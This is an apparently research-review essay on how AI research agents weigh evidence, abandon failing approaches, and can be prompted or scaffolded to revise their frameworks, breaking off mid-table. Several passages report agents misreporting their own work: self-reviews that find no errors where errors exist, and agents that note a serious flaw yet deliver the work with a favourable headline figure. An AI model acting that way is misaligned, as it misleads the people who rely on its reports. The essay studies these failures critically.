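Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws may keep language models from accepting altered ones. The table supports a weaker claim for Astra. Four observations are enough for a real classic law because the agent already knows the formula and only has to set its constants. It doesn't already know the formula for an altered law, so a fall from 100% to 20% could happen without any reluctance to believe the data.

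When Astra chose its own experiments, it predicted the altered classics within tolerance 95% of the time. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that every real law fails the prediction test in its altered world, so Astra could not have done this using the familiar laws. In a separate test, they gave the agent a formula that contained both the real and altered versions of the law, with a hidden switch between them. With four observations, Astra's predictions for the altered classics were within tolerance every time, so it readily accepted an unfamiliar law when someone else had written it down.

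The 1.7% for exact formulas mostly reflects how hard exact recovery is, rather than a failure to abandon the old law. For the new laws, which Astra could not have memorised, the figures for real and altered versions are nearly the same (19% and 17%). Zhao and colleagues report that strong models tend to fit polynomials, which can predict well without resembling the true formula. In these cases, Astra had abandoned the wrong framework without finding the right one.

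Weaker models had more trouble with their own experiments. GPT-5.5 predicted 85% of the altered classics within tolerance, GPT-5.6 Sol 63% and GPT-5.6 Terra 35%. On the altered new laws, Terra did worse with its own experiments (6%) than with four preset observations (31%). This may be partly because an agent must stop once its confidence in one hypothesis reaches a set threshold, so an agent that becomes sure too early can't correct itself. Astra also needed time, solving 31% of the altered new laws after eight of its own experiments and 99% by the end.

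Models can also accept a new rule without applying it consistently. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes a world in which every measurable quantity, such as the swing of a pendulum or the temperature of a sealed cup, shrinks by 1% a second. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to work out the rules from the descriptions and use them to predict new situations, five times each. All 60 numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size, most often because the model calculated as if energy were what decays. For a spring that starts with a swing of 10 centimetres, the world's rule gives 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds. If the energy shrank by 1% a second instead, the swing would still be about 6 centimetres, because energy depends on the square of the swing.

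Zhang then asked the models to review their own work. Across this world and two others, 30 trials contained an error in the earlier steps, and in 22 of them the model's review reported no errors.

### What agents do with evidence along the way

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) examines how agents reach their answers. The researchers ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, with tasks ranging from setting up molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution.

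To analyse behaviour, Ríos-García and colleagues sampled traces, the written records of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and linked the steps that depended on each other. The researchers then counted the traces that contained certain patterns.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
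| The agent gathers evidence and does not use it | 68% |
| The agent states a hypothesis and does not test it | 53% |
| The agent revises a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The labels themselves seem reliable. On 25 traces, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with human annotators 95.7% of the time, compared with 92.6% between the humans.

The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent, so an agent whose first hypothesis was always right would score 0%. The share of refutations that led to a revision would be more useful.

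Leaving evidence unused is not always a mistake. The rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks where the agent follows a known procedure and can often ignore an intermediate result without harm. It was 60% in tasks that require forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying ions. The 60% is more worrying, because in these tasks the agent can reach the answer only by using the evidence.

The models are also old by late-2026 standards, so the 68% is a poor guide to what the best current agents do. GPT-4o dates from 2024. On SciResearch-Eval, Sonnet 4.5 rarely named the missing physics, while Claude Fable 5.2 usually did.

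### Removing and reversing the evidence

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested newer agents in October 2026 by editing the data used to answer questions. They used 18 multiple-choice questions about published single-cell studies, which measure how active each gene is in individual cells. For each question, they made one version of the data without the evidence for the right answer and another in which the evidence supported a different option. They checked every edit by recalculating the statistic that determines the answer.

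One question was which gene identified endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li either deleted PECAM1 from the data or swapped its values with those of PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells. When PECAM1 was deleted, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that the gene "is not in the dataset's gene list" and then chose it as "the only option left". Zhang and Li call this noticing without acting.

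Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 each ran three times on every version. These agents earned 95% of the available credit with the original data and 83% with no data, so they could produce most of the answers from prior knowledge.

After the evidence disappeared, the agents' average confidence fell from 90 to 69 out of 100, and only 16% of runs still reported that the data fully supported their answer. The agents had usually noticed the loss, but only 35% of runs stated that the data were insufficient to answer the question, and 84% of those gave the original answer anyway.

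Much of this apparent stubbornness came from the answer format, which forced the agents to choose a gene. Deleting PECAM1 removes the evidence for it but leaves the evidence against the other three genes, so choosing PECAM1 by elimination is reasonable. When Zhang and Li added an "insufficient data" option, the agents chose it in 57% of runs with deleted data and never when the data were intact. Credit for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%.

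Reversed evidence is a better test because the data then support a definite alternative. The Claude agents chose that alternative in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra followed the reversed data at similar rates, 65% and 63%. The extra option made little difference here, reducing credit for the original answer from 30% to 21%.

Zhang and Li tested whether the agents failed because they couldn't read the data or because they already knew too much about the genes. They took ten questions that involve gene names and replaced every name with a meaningless code in both the data and the text. The table shows the Claude agents' results.

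| | Real gene names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |

The agents could analyse the data, but when the names were recognisable, they often answered from memory instead. Zhang and Li acknowledge that hiding the names may also have removed other hints. Still, the result is the clearest evidence that knowledge from training can override a measurement an agent is able to interpret.

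Accuracy on the original data did not predict which agents would follow the evidence. Zhang and Li counted how often an agent met three conditions together: it answered the original question correctly, reacted when the evidence disappeared, and followed the evidence when it reversed. Sonnet 5 got every original question right but met all three conditions in only 31% of runs. Haiku 4.5, the least accurate agent, met them in 56%, partly because it changed its answer more often after the evidence disappeared.

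### Is it rational to distrust the data?

A scientist whose data contradict well-established biology may reasonably suspect the data. In Duhem's terms, an auxiliary assumption may be wrong, such as the assumption that every column in a file is labelled correctly. One of Zhang and Li's questions was about RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive protein in the retina's rod cells. In the reversed data, RHO was far more active in cone cells. Sonnet 5 concluded that the cell labels were right, wrote that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated", and answered rods.

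This response can be justified. Suppose that, before seeing the data, an agent thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that a column is mislabelled and a one in a million chance that RHO really is most active in cones. If both explanations make the surprising measurement equally likely, the agent should still consider the mislabelled column a thousand times more likely after seeing it.

Sonnet 5 was also correct, since Zhang and Li had moved the values. Their measure counts its answer as a failure because it scores answers on whether they follow the supplied data. That standard is right for finding out what a dataset shows, but not for finding out which cells use the gene when the dataset is only one source among many.

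In the transcripts, few agents reasoned this carefully. Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict between the data and known biology. Only 13% of them claimed the data fully supported the answer, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the reversed evidence. So these agents generally knew their answer lacked support, but most gave no reason for setting the data aside. In one such run, Opus 5.5 wrote that it had chosen a gene by ruling out the others, "not because the data show it".

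Zhang and Li also argue that agents with reasonable doubts should readily accept changes that look biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of different cell types. The Claude agents followed these changes in 67% of runs, only slightly more than the overall 61%. But Zhang and Li accept that two of the seven questions about proportions allow a second valid analysis. On the other five, the agents followed the data in 80% of runs, every time on four questions and never on the fifth. On the 11 questions where the edit changed a gene's activity, they followed it in 58% of runs. With so few questions the difference is uncertain, but it suggests that plausibility did influence the agents, even when they didn't say so.

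Their other objection is harder to answer: an agent that questions data only when they contradict the expected answer will rarely discover that the expectation was wrong. If the agent suspects a mislabelled column, it can check whether other genes typical of rods are still active in the rods and whether the RHO values look out of place beside them. It can also report the conflict along with its answer, so that someone can check the file.

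The defence is weaker in the simulated worlds. The instructions in DiscoverPhysics warned agents that the laws might differ from ours, so a conflict with established physics was no reason to reject a measurement. An agent could still blame noise, as Opus 4.7 did in the world with invisible particles, but it could have tested that explanation by repeating the measurement.

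## When agents abandon a failing approach

An agent that doubts a single measurement can repeat it in minutes. Giving up a whole approach is harder, because hours or days of work may depend on it. An agent pivots when it changes its approach, for example by adopting a new representation of the data, a new objective or a new theory. It returns when it goes back to an approach it had set aside, and it restarts when it discards its work and explores the question afresh. When Vulcan failed to appear, Le Verrier only tuned his theory, by adjusting the planet's predicted orbit.

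### When it pays to switch

The right moment to pivot depends on the alternatives. Suppose an agent's approach has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound approach succeeds in 20% of trials, and an unsound one never does. After $n$ failures in a row, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

$$0.2\times\frac{0.5\times0.8^n}{0.5\times0.8^n+0.5},$$

where the fraction is the chance that the approach is sound, given the failures. The agent could instead try a fresh alternative with a 30% chance of being sound and the same success rate. The first trial of the alternative succeeds with a probability of 0.3 × 0.2, or 6.0%.

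| Failures so far | Chance that the approach is sound | Chance that the next trial succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 44% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 39% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 34% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 29% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 25% | 4.9% |

After three failures the first approach is still the better choice, but after a fourth it is slightly worse than the alternative. If the alternative then fails its first trial, its chance of success drops to 5.1%, and the agent should return to the first approach. The best policy goes back and forth between the two if switching takes no effort. If it does take effort, the agent should stay longer with each approach, but it still needs a record of the ones it has set aside.

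The agent should switch after the first failure if the alternative is as promising as the original approach was at the start, but only after the tenth if the alternative has a 10% chance of being sound. If sound approaches succeeded in only 5% of trials, each failure would be weaker evidence against the original approach, and the agent should switch to an alternative with a 30% chance of being sound after the 17th failure instead of the fourth.

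There is therefore no correct rate of pivoting. An agent that rarely pivots may be stubborn, or it may have nothing better to try, and you can't tell which by counting its pivots. The calculation also assumes that the agent can estimate these chances and already has an alternative in mind, but in research, thinking of a good alternative may be the hardest part.

### How people and agents change their code

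*TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and agents revise a machine-learning program over a whole project. It drew on 4,465 public work histories from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and on two agents' work in seven of the same competitions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, edits a single copy of a program, runs it and edits it again. MLEvolve grows a tree of candidate programs and keeps several branches active at once. Both agents used the language model GPT-5.4-mini, and the comparison covers runs with a 12-hour limit.

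Yan and colleagues counted an edit as a pivot if it changed the type of model at the core of the program, the representation of the data, the objective or the validation method. They counted a new version as a return if it resembled a much earlier version more closely than it did the one just before it, with something different in between.

| Behaviour | Humans | Codex | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
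| Edits that were pivots | 25% | 9% | 58% |
| Versions that returned to an earlier approach | 9.1% (top group) | 1 of 658 | 0 of 344 |
| Drops in score later recovered | 79% (top group) | 89% | 41% |

MLEvolve's frequent pivots did not improve its results. Yan and colleagues scored each of the three edits after a pivot as +1 if the result improved and −1 if it got worse. The average was +0.089 for humans and −0.008 for MLEvolve, whose gains and losses cancelled out. Codex rarely pivoted but gained about as much as humans when it did, which suggests that it should have pivoted more often.

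Codex spent much of its time on tuning instead. Competitors often combine several models into one prediction, and 78% of Codex's edits to such combinations only changed how much weight each existing model received. In the human projects, reweighting made the next version 5.8 percentage points less likely to improve, while adding or changing a model made improvement 6.4 points more likely.

The clearest difference is that Codex returned to an earlier approach only once. At the top humans' rate, it would have done so about 60 times. When the top humans went back, they ended up with a better score than the version they had returned to in 78% of cases. Codex recovered from most drops in score, but it did so by continuing to edit the worse version. Only 56% of its recoveries reached a new best score, compared with 96% for the top humans.

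These gaps do not show that agents in general pivot badly. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, and a stronger one might choose its pivots better. The human projects ran for weeks, which gave people more time to reconsider. People could also build on each other's public work, and 8.6% of the human projects in the comparison began as a copy of someone else's. The agents' instructions forbade them to look for other people's solutions. It makes sense to pivot sooner when better alternatives are available, so some of the difference may be due to people's access to each other's work.

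The 9% for Codex is uncertain as well. Its ten runs ranged from 3 edits to 1,017. Pivots made up about 2% to 5% of the edits in the six longest runs but about 60% in two runs with seven or eight edits. Pooling all the edits gives 2.8%, so Codex may have pivoted even less often than the table shows.

MLEvolve's lack of returns to earlier programs may be partly due to how Yan and colleagues counted them. They treated each path from the root of the tree to a tip as a separate history. When MLEvolve goes back to an early program, it grows a new branch from it, so the return would not appear in any single path. This explanation does not apply to Codex, but a planning prompt changed some of Codex's other habits, so not all of them are fixed properties of the model.

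### Six approaches in fourteen hours

An agent in a Kaggle competition can use its score to check whether a change helped, but much research has no such score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this harder case in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then asked researchers who had written the paper to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the result, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

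They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data meets data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 of model usage, additional computing for experiments, and open web access. A separate AI reviewer could criticise each draft.

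The agents did the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the scaffold. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

In the project on unfamiliar data, the agent considered six approaches and dropped all of them within the first fourteen hours. About 110 hours remained before the original deadline, but the agent never tried a new approach or started again. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing from this negative result that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewer made almost the same objection, writing that a null result from six hand-designed statistics did not show that there was no advantage to find.

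The agent made two mistakes. First, it gave up each approach on weak evidence, since its tests used small datasets or artificial changes to the data. If a sound approach passes a quick test only 20% of the time, failing the test lowers a 50% chance of soundness only to 44%, as in the table of failures above. Second, when it ran out of approaches, it did not look for more or return to the ones it had barely tested, although it had most of its time and money left. Being more willing to pivot would have corrected the second mistake but could have made the first worse.

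The agent studying personas also stopped exploring early, but for a different reason. It planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but after about five hours the first had given some basic positive results, and the agent ignored the other two. When an early test then failed to support its planned main finding, it too turned to a negative result.

Criticism did not make either agent reconsider its approach. Over 15 rounds of revision, the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but kept the same data and methods. They could have given the question to a subagent, a second copy of the model that starts with no memory of the failed attempts. They routinely used subagents for other work but rarely for this. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

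Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the failures come from a lack of creativity or from the agents becoming locked into their first view. The remedy depends on the cause, because an agent without ideas needs better alternatives, while an agent that is locked in needs a reason to consider the ones it has. Some evidence points to a lack of creativity. The graders found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but David Africa, who graded the persona paper, observed that the later ones "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

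To check whether OpenClaw was the cause, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent had the opposite budget problem and spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying one hypothesis after another. It began testing a candidate at scale only when most of the money was gone. Its paper also reported a negative finding and contained no new contribution.

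Two projects are too few to give a failure rate, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The design also required each agent to submit a paper. An agent that had run out of ideas could stop only by writing a negative-results paper, so the decision to write one is weak evidence of poor judgement. The requirement does not explain why the agent made that decision on the first day.

### Finding a flaw and leaving it in place

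*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such failures on a larger scale. Its benchmark, AutoResearchEval, contains 100 tasks based on published papers in seven scientific fields. In most tasks, the agent receives an unresolved problem and what was known before the paper, and has to produce its own study. Eight combinations of scaffold and language model each attempted every task once, for a total of 800 runs. The models ranged from GPT-5 mini to Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. At the end of each run, the agent reviewed its own report.

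An AI judge then read the code, logs, data and report from every run and looked for 45 kinds of failure. The most common was that the agent found a serious flaw in its own work and delivered the work without fixing it. The judge found this in 660 of the 800 runs, or 82.5%.

One agent compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting the energy used by heating and cooling systems. The simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, barely better than predicting the average every time, so beating it meant little. The agent wrote in its own review that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network, or added a comparison with a forecast that repeats the last value, which would have taken about one line of code. It did neither, and opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

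Another agent had to recover hidden physical quantities in six problems and was scored on the average result. After four attempts, the average was −2.03, mainly because one problem scored −12.1. The agent recognized this, made one more unsuccessful attempt at that problem, and then spent its remaining effort on a problem where it already beat the reference result. This raised that problem's score from 0.38 to 0.79, but the average by only 0.07. Halving the worst problem's negative score would have raised the average by about 1. The agent had already improved that score from −56.5, so one failed attempt was a poor reason to give up.

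The judge recorded failures to change the plan far less often. Persisting with a dead end, over-tuning minor settings and stopping too early together account for roughly 390 of the 12,712 recorded failures. The judge may have missed some, because deciding that an agent should have changed course requires considering what else the agent could have done, whereas a flaw that the agent described in its own review is easy to find.

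The 82.5% also needs some caution. On a sample of 50 runs, the judge agreed fairly well with human experts overall, but Fei and colleagues consider labels about reasoning and self-review, including this one, less reliable than the rest. Agents reviewed their work at the end, when they might have had little budget left for repairs, and Fei and colleagues did not compare failures with the remaining budget. They attribute the problem to the language models instead of the scaffolds because it appeared in all eight combinations. But no model ran in more than one scaffold, and all eight combinations followed the same sequence of stages, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

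For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, for 15 follow-up studies that nobody had published and the conditions that a good study would have to meet. Nine agents attempted each one, and none of the 135 submissions met all the conditions. Lack of time is a less likely explanation here, because the agents had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the software restarted it and asked whether its work was complete, up to five times.

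Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found what they call insufficient backtracking in 34 of them. In these runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and then documented the shortfall or accepted a weaker solution. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was developing a new way to calculate the forces between atoms. Its method beat the existing one on part of the data but did worse when fitted to all of it, and on all three materials used to test transfer. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent wrote the paper around these results instead of trying a different method.

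In cases like this, the agent keeps its approach and gives up the goal, even though the scientists asked for a working method and the agent still had time to look for one. Reporting the shortfall is still better than hiding it, and a failed method can be a useful finding.

The 64 records may not cover the newest models. They came from a pool of 105 submissions, the number seven agents would produce, although Lee and colleagues write that the sample spans all nine agents. The pool probably leaves out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which did best on the scientists' conditions.

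### Leaving hard questions too early

An agent can also abandon an approach too soon. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) studied this in Station, a simulated research community in which six agents choose their own directions, run experiments and read each other's papers. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Without a score, agents may drift towards easier questions and then argue that these are important. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there.

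Du and Chung gave the agents the question behind a published paper, withheld its results, and counted how many of its findings the agents rediscovered. In one task, the question was whether a neural network that solves box-pushing puzzles makes internal plans. Station normally includes two mechanisms that discourage early pivots. The agents recovered 75.8% of the paper's findings with both mechanisms in place and 57.9% without them. The average research project was also shorter without them, at 55.5 rounds compared with 67.0.

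The loss was largest for findings that build on earlier ones. For instance, an agent has to locate the plan inside the network before it can change the network's behaviour by altering that plan. Agents without the two mechanisms tended to keep locating new things and did not go on to alter what they had found. In another task, agents had to explain how a type of neural network represents time. Even with the mechanisms, they often worked on improving the network's memory, which they could measure with a score, and neglected the explanation, which was the original paper's aim.

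These results come from three runs with the mechanisms and three without. Du and Chung removed both mechanisms at once, and one mechanism also prompts agents to reassess the value of their work, so persistence may not explain the whole difference. The questions also came from papers that a leading conference had selected for oral presentation, so they were already known to yield useful results. Persistence is less valuable in ordinary research, where many questions do not, and it only wastes time when an agent's approach is unsound.

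### Where agents search well

Agents do better when they can measure their progress with a reliable score. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analysed 10,469 experiments in which Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed systems to detect collisions in dashcam video. The agents worked for 27 days and could choose among 108,000 combinations of components and settings. Li examined whether they tried different architectures (basic designs) or only tuned the settings of one.

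The choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in performance, and settings within an architecture explained the other 6%. On a second collision dataset, architecture explained 75%. After 50 experiments, the agents' search reached an average precision of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for a random search. The agents also found a successful combination of components that no person had proposed.

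This is good evidence that the agents did more than tune a single design, because otherwise architecture could not explain much of the variation. It is weaker evidence that they gave up failing approaches. The 94% measures how much the architectures differed in performance, and it would be high even if the agents had spent far too long on the bad ones. The agents also chose from a fixed list of options, so they did not have to come up with alternatives themselves.

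*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 36 tasks. Each task starts with a program that works but is slow or otherwise poor, and the agent has between 2 and 12 hours to improve it. Agents did best when they kept measuring, editing and using the results, and this persistence predicted success better than the quality of the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.68 on average, compared with 0.50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.36 for GPT-5.4. Many of the weaker agents stopped early or used up their time without much progress.

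This is compatible with the case for pivoting, because an agent can keep testing while it changes its approach many times. Xu and colleagues measured persistence with the task, not with one idea. Their tasks also favour persistence, because a person had already found a better solution to every one, so an agent could be certain that an improvement existed. Nobody had that assurance in *Into the Unknown*, and Lee and colleagues found no sign there that an agent met more of the scientists' conditions in its longer runs than in its shorter ones.

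The AutoLab scores also show roughly how much restarting could help. Each agent attempted each task three times from the beginning. When only the best of the three attempts counts, GPT-5.4's score rises from 0.36 to 0.53, Kimi K2.6's from 0.46 to 0.60, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 0.68 to 0.76. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on long AI research projects, likewise concludes that agents do not consistently reproduce their best behaviour. An agent whose results vary this much could gain a lot by starting over, provided that it has the resources for extra attempts and can tell which one was best. A score makes it easy to identify the best attempt, but in the shadow evaluations the agents would have had to judge this for themselves.

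The strongest evidence in the agents' favour comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which separates the choice of experiments from the ability to write code. The language model under test chooses each experiment and interprets the result, while a second agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks are AI research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt has a budget of 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

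Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, typically needing less than half as much computing to reach the same result. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changed the figure.

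TasteVal does not count how often agents change approach, but it is hard to see how an agent could be this efficient if it spent long periods on approaches that were not working. The best current models can therefore probably drop a failing experiment promptly when the problem is fixed and feedback is quick, as it was by design in these tasks. The leading models have improved mostly in speed. Since December 2025, their efficiency has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results relative to the experts has doubled only about every 15 months.

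Having a score to improve may not explain why some agents changed course and others did not, because the studies also used different models. The agents in the shadow evaluations ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody has repeated those projects with Opus 5.5. *Into the Unknown* offers a partial comparison, because it tested both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 on research without a single score to improve. Opus 4.8 met 60% of the individual conditions that the scientists had set for their studies, and Opus 5.5 met 80%. The newer model therefore did better at this kind of work too, although it did not meet all the conditions for any of the 15 studies.

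## Ways to teach agents to revise their framework

One way to get an agent that revises its framework more reliably is to wait for a newer model. Researchers have also tried to improve existing models. The simplest approach is to add text to the prompt. Other approaches are to change the software around the model, let it reason for longer, or train it.

### Instructions

Weston and colleagues added one of three short hints to the prompt for the heated-plate tasks. The first described general good practice, such as checking for patterns in the residuals. The second warned that the fitted ranges assume a correct simulator and told the agent to widen them if the simulator was inadequate. The third described GPT-6 Astra's strategy of finding conditions where the simulator is accurate, confirming that it fits there, and using only the data from those conditions.

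The table covers the tasks with missing physics. It gives the coverage and, where the interval score detectably changed, the size of the improvement.

| Hint | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 56% | 49% |
| General good practice | 67%, 1.4 times better | 55% | 52% |
| Widen the ranges | 63% | 56% | 50% |
| Astra's strategy | 66%, 2.5 times better | 57%, 1.6 times better | 56%, 1.8 times better |

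Weston and colleagues wrote the third hint after studying Astra's runs on the same tasks, so they repeated the test on new ones. The scores improved by similar factors, 2.2 for Opus and 1.7 for the other two. The agents also followed the advice. On the new tasks, the share of Opus's runs that included a low-power experiment rose from 6% to 93%, and its typical error fell from 13% to 6%. But its ranges also narrowed, so they still often missed the true value. A smaller miss improves the interval score but not coverage.

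Opus's results on the original tasks show where the strategy helped:

| Missing effect | Coverage without and with the hint | Typical error without and with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Conductivity that changes with temperature | 73%, 98% | 6%, 0.7% |
| Heat radiating from the front | 70%, 63% | 11%, 4% |
| Glued joint | 77%, 80% | 35%, 24% |
| Heat escaping through the sides | 35%, 32% | 21%, 21% |

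Gentle heating almost removes the first effect. For radiation, the agent also needed shorter experiments, and for the glued joint it had to work out where in the plate the simulator failed. The hint mentioned shorter times and different thermometer positions, but Opus mostly just reduced the heating. An instruction can give an agent a method it would not have thought of, but the agent still has to adapt that method to the fault.

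Yan and colleagues tried a longer set of instructions on Codex, which had spent most of its time in Kaggle competitions tuning and had rarely changed approach. They banned some habits, such as long runs of parameter tweaks, and recommended practices common among successful human competitors. Every 30 minutes they also reminded the agent to check, among other things, whether it had spent three or more steps on the same kind of work.

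Edits that only reweighted existing models became about five times rarer, and small early edits went from almost none to more than the top humans made. The prompt banned validating on a single held-out set, and the agent stopped doing it completely, although top humans did it in about a quarter of their versions. The agent could not tell from the ban how much of this validation was reasonable.

There is no sign that the prompt made the agent switch between kinds of work more often, which is the behaviour closest to pivoting. The prompt included an instruction to rotate between validation, features, models and ensembles (combinations of models), but the main kind of work changed in only 2.2% of steps, compared with 7.1% without the prompt and 13% to 14% for humans. This measure is based on the whole program, so a program with a lot of ensemble code may count as ensemble work whatever the agent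 edits.

Scores improved in five of the seven competitions. In two of those five, the run without the prompt had barely worked. With the prompt, one score rose from 0.545 (guessing gives 0.5) to 0.877, and the other from 0.023 to 0.781. Most comparisons used one run per condition, so the prompt may have prevented a few failed runs without improving the agent's research judgement. Reminders without the planning advice gave smaller gains in three competitions and a much worse result in another, which suggests most of the benefit came from the advice.

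### Part of an earlier run

A prompt can include excerpts of good research instead of a description of it. Ríos-García and colleagues started agents with steps copied from an earlier run at the same task, including the tool calls and their results. Some agents received only the first one or two steps, and others received all but the last one or two.

Agents improved on routine tasks, such as building a standard machine-learning program, when they received just one or two steps from a successful run. On tasks that require forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying an unknown molecule, they improved only when they received nearly the whole run.

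A nearly complete run already contains most of the evidence and may come close to the answer, so the gain doesn't show that the agents learned how to respond to evidence. Giving the agent a successful run on a different problem would test that better, because it could copy the method but not the findings. Models newer than the three tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) may also learn more from a partial example.

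### Imposed procedure

A scaffold can require certain steps instead of recommending them. Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that better scaffolds will help much. In their statistical model of success, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the scaffold for 1.5%. But they compared only two general-purpose scaffolds, which differ mainly in how the agent expresses its actions, so their result is weak evidence about a scaffold designed to enforce scientific method.

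Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a scaffold of that kind, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. It works as follows:

1. The agent registers a hypothesis, an observation that the hypothesis predicts, and the probability that it is true.
2. It runs a test and attaches the result as evidence. For calculations and analyses, it must certify that the method was adequate and the result valid, or the probability cannot change.
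3. It states a new probability and gives a reason.
4. It can mark the hypothesis as supported at 80% or above and as refuted at 20% or below. If it cannot test the hypothesis any further, it sets it aside and records why.

The software rejects verdicts that break these thresholds and keeps a permanent log. The agent can refine or merge hypotheses only after testing them or reaching a verdict on them.

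Takahara and Mizoguchi used the protocol to study which crystal structures a fixed machine-learned model of atomic forces favors, and why. In one run, an agent based on GPT-5.5 gave a textbook explanation a probability of 50% and lowered it to 14% after testing. It then refined the explanation and gave the new version 58%, which it later lowered to 18%. The agent abandoned this line of explanation and found an exception elsewhere in the crystal that became part of its final rule. A person can follow each of these decisions in the log.

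For comparison, Takahara and Mizoguchi ran GPT-5.5 in a scaffold that plans, acts and replans. Tests made up 83% of this agent's research steps, and it never updated a stated probability. The agent using the protocol made an update after evidence 78% of the time. Much of this difference arises because only the protocol gives the agent a tool for recording probabilities. They did not compare the accuracy of the two agents' answers.

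The protocol also leaves the most important judgements to the agent, which chooses each probability and certifies its own evidence. No hypothesis that started above 70% was ever overturned. Hypotheses made by merging earlier ones started at 81% on average, already above the threshold for support. An agent could therefore document a confident mistake carefully without correcting it. If all its hypotheses share a false assumption, that assumption may never appear in the register.

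Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest replacing some of the agent's self-assessment with automatic checks or an independent auditor. When the hypothesis is a fitted model, the sequential class test could be one such check. The procedure still needs a capable model. GPT-5.5 reached a final decision on every hypothesis, while GPT-5.4-mini left 36% open. In one run, GPT-4.1 did its calculations but never attached the results to a hypothesis.

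Station, the simulated research community, has rules for the opposite purpose, to stop agents from leaving hard questions too early. In Du and Chung's version, each agent writes a proposal that states its research direction, why the work matters and how long it will continue. A supervising agent enforces this plan and allows changes only in exceptional cases, such as when essential software is missing.

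Every 50 rounds, each agent also has to pause and assess its work as a human researcher in the field might. GPT-5.5 writes this assessment, whichever language model the agent normally uses, to make it more independent. After 71.7% of 92 pauses, the agent's next experiments deepened or checked its existing work. One pause usefully redirected an agent that had been studying how a puzzle-solving network represents fixed walls. The agent realised that this had little to do with planning and applied the same method to the movable boxes.

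These two mechanisms helped Station's agents rediscover more findings, but they could hurt an agent whose framework is wrong. Commitments should therefore include an exit condition, such as the current model class failing a test the agent chose in advance.

### More reasoning

The largest measured improvement came from letting a model reason for longer. Weston and colleagues ran Opus 5.5 at four reasoning settings without a hint. The table shows its results on the tasks with missing physics. Tokens are the word pieces that a language model writes.

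| Setting | Coverage | Named the missing effect | Interval score | Tokens per run |
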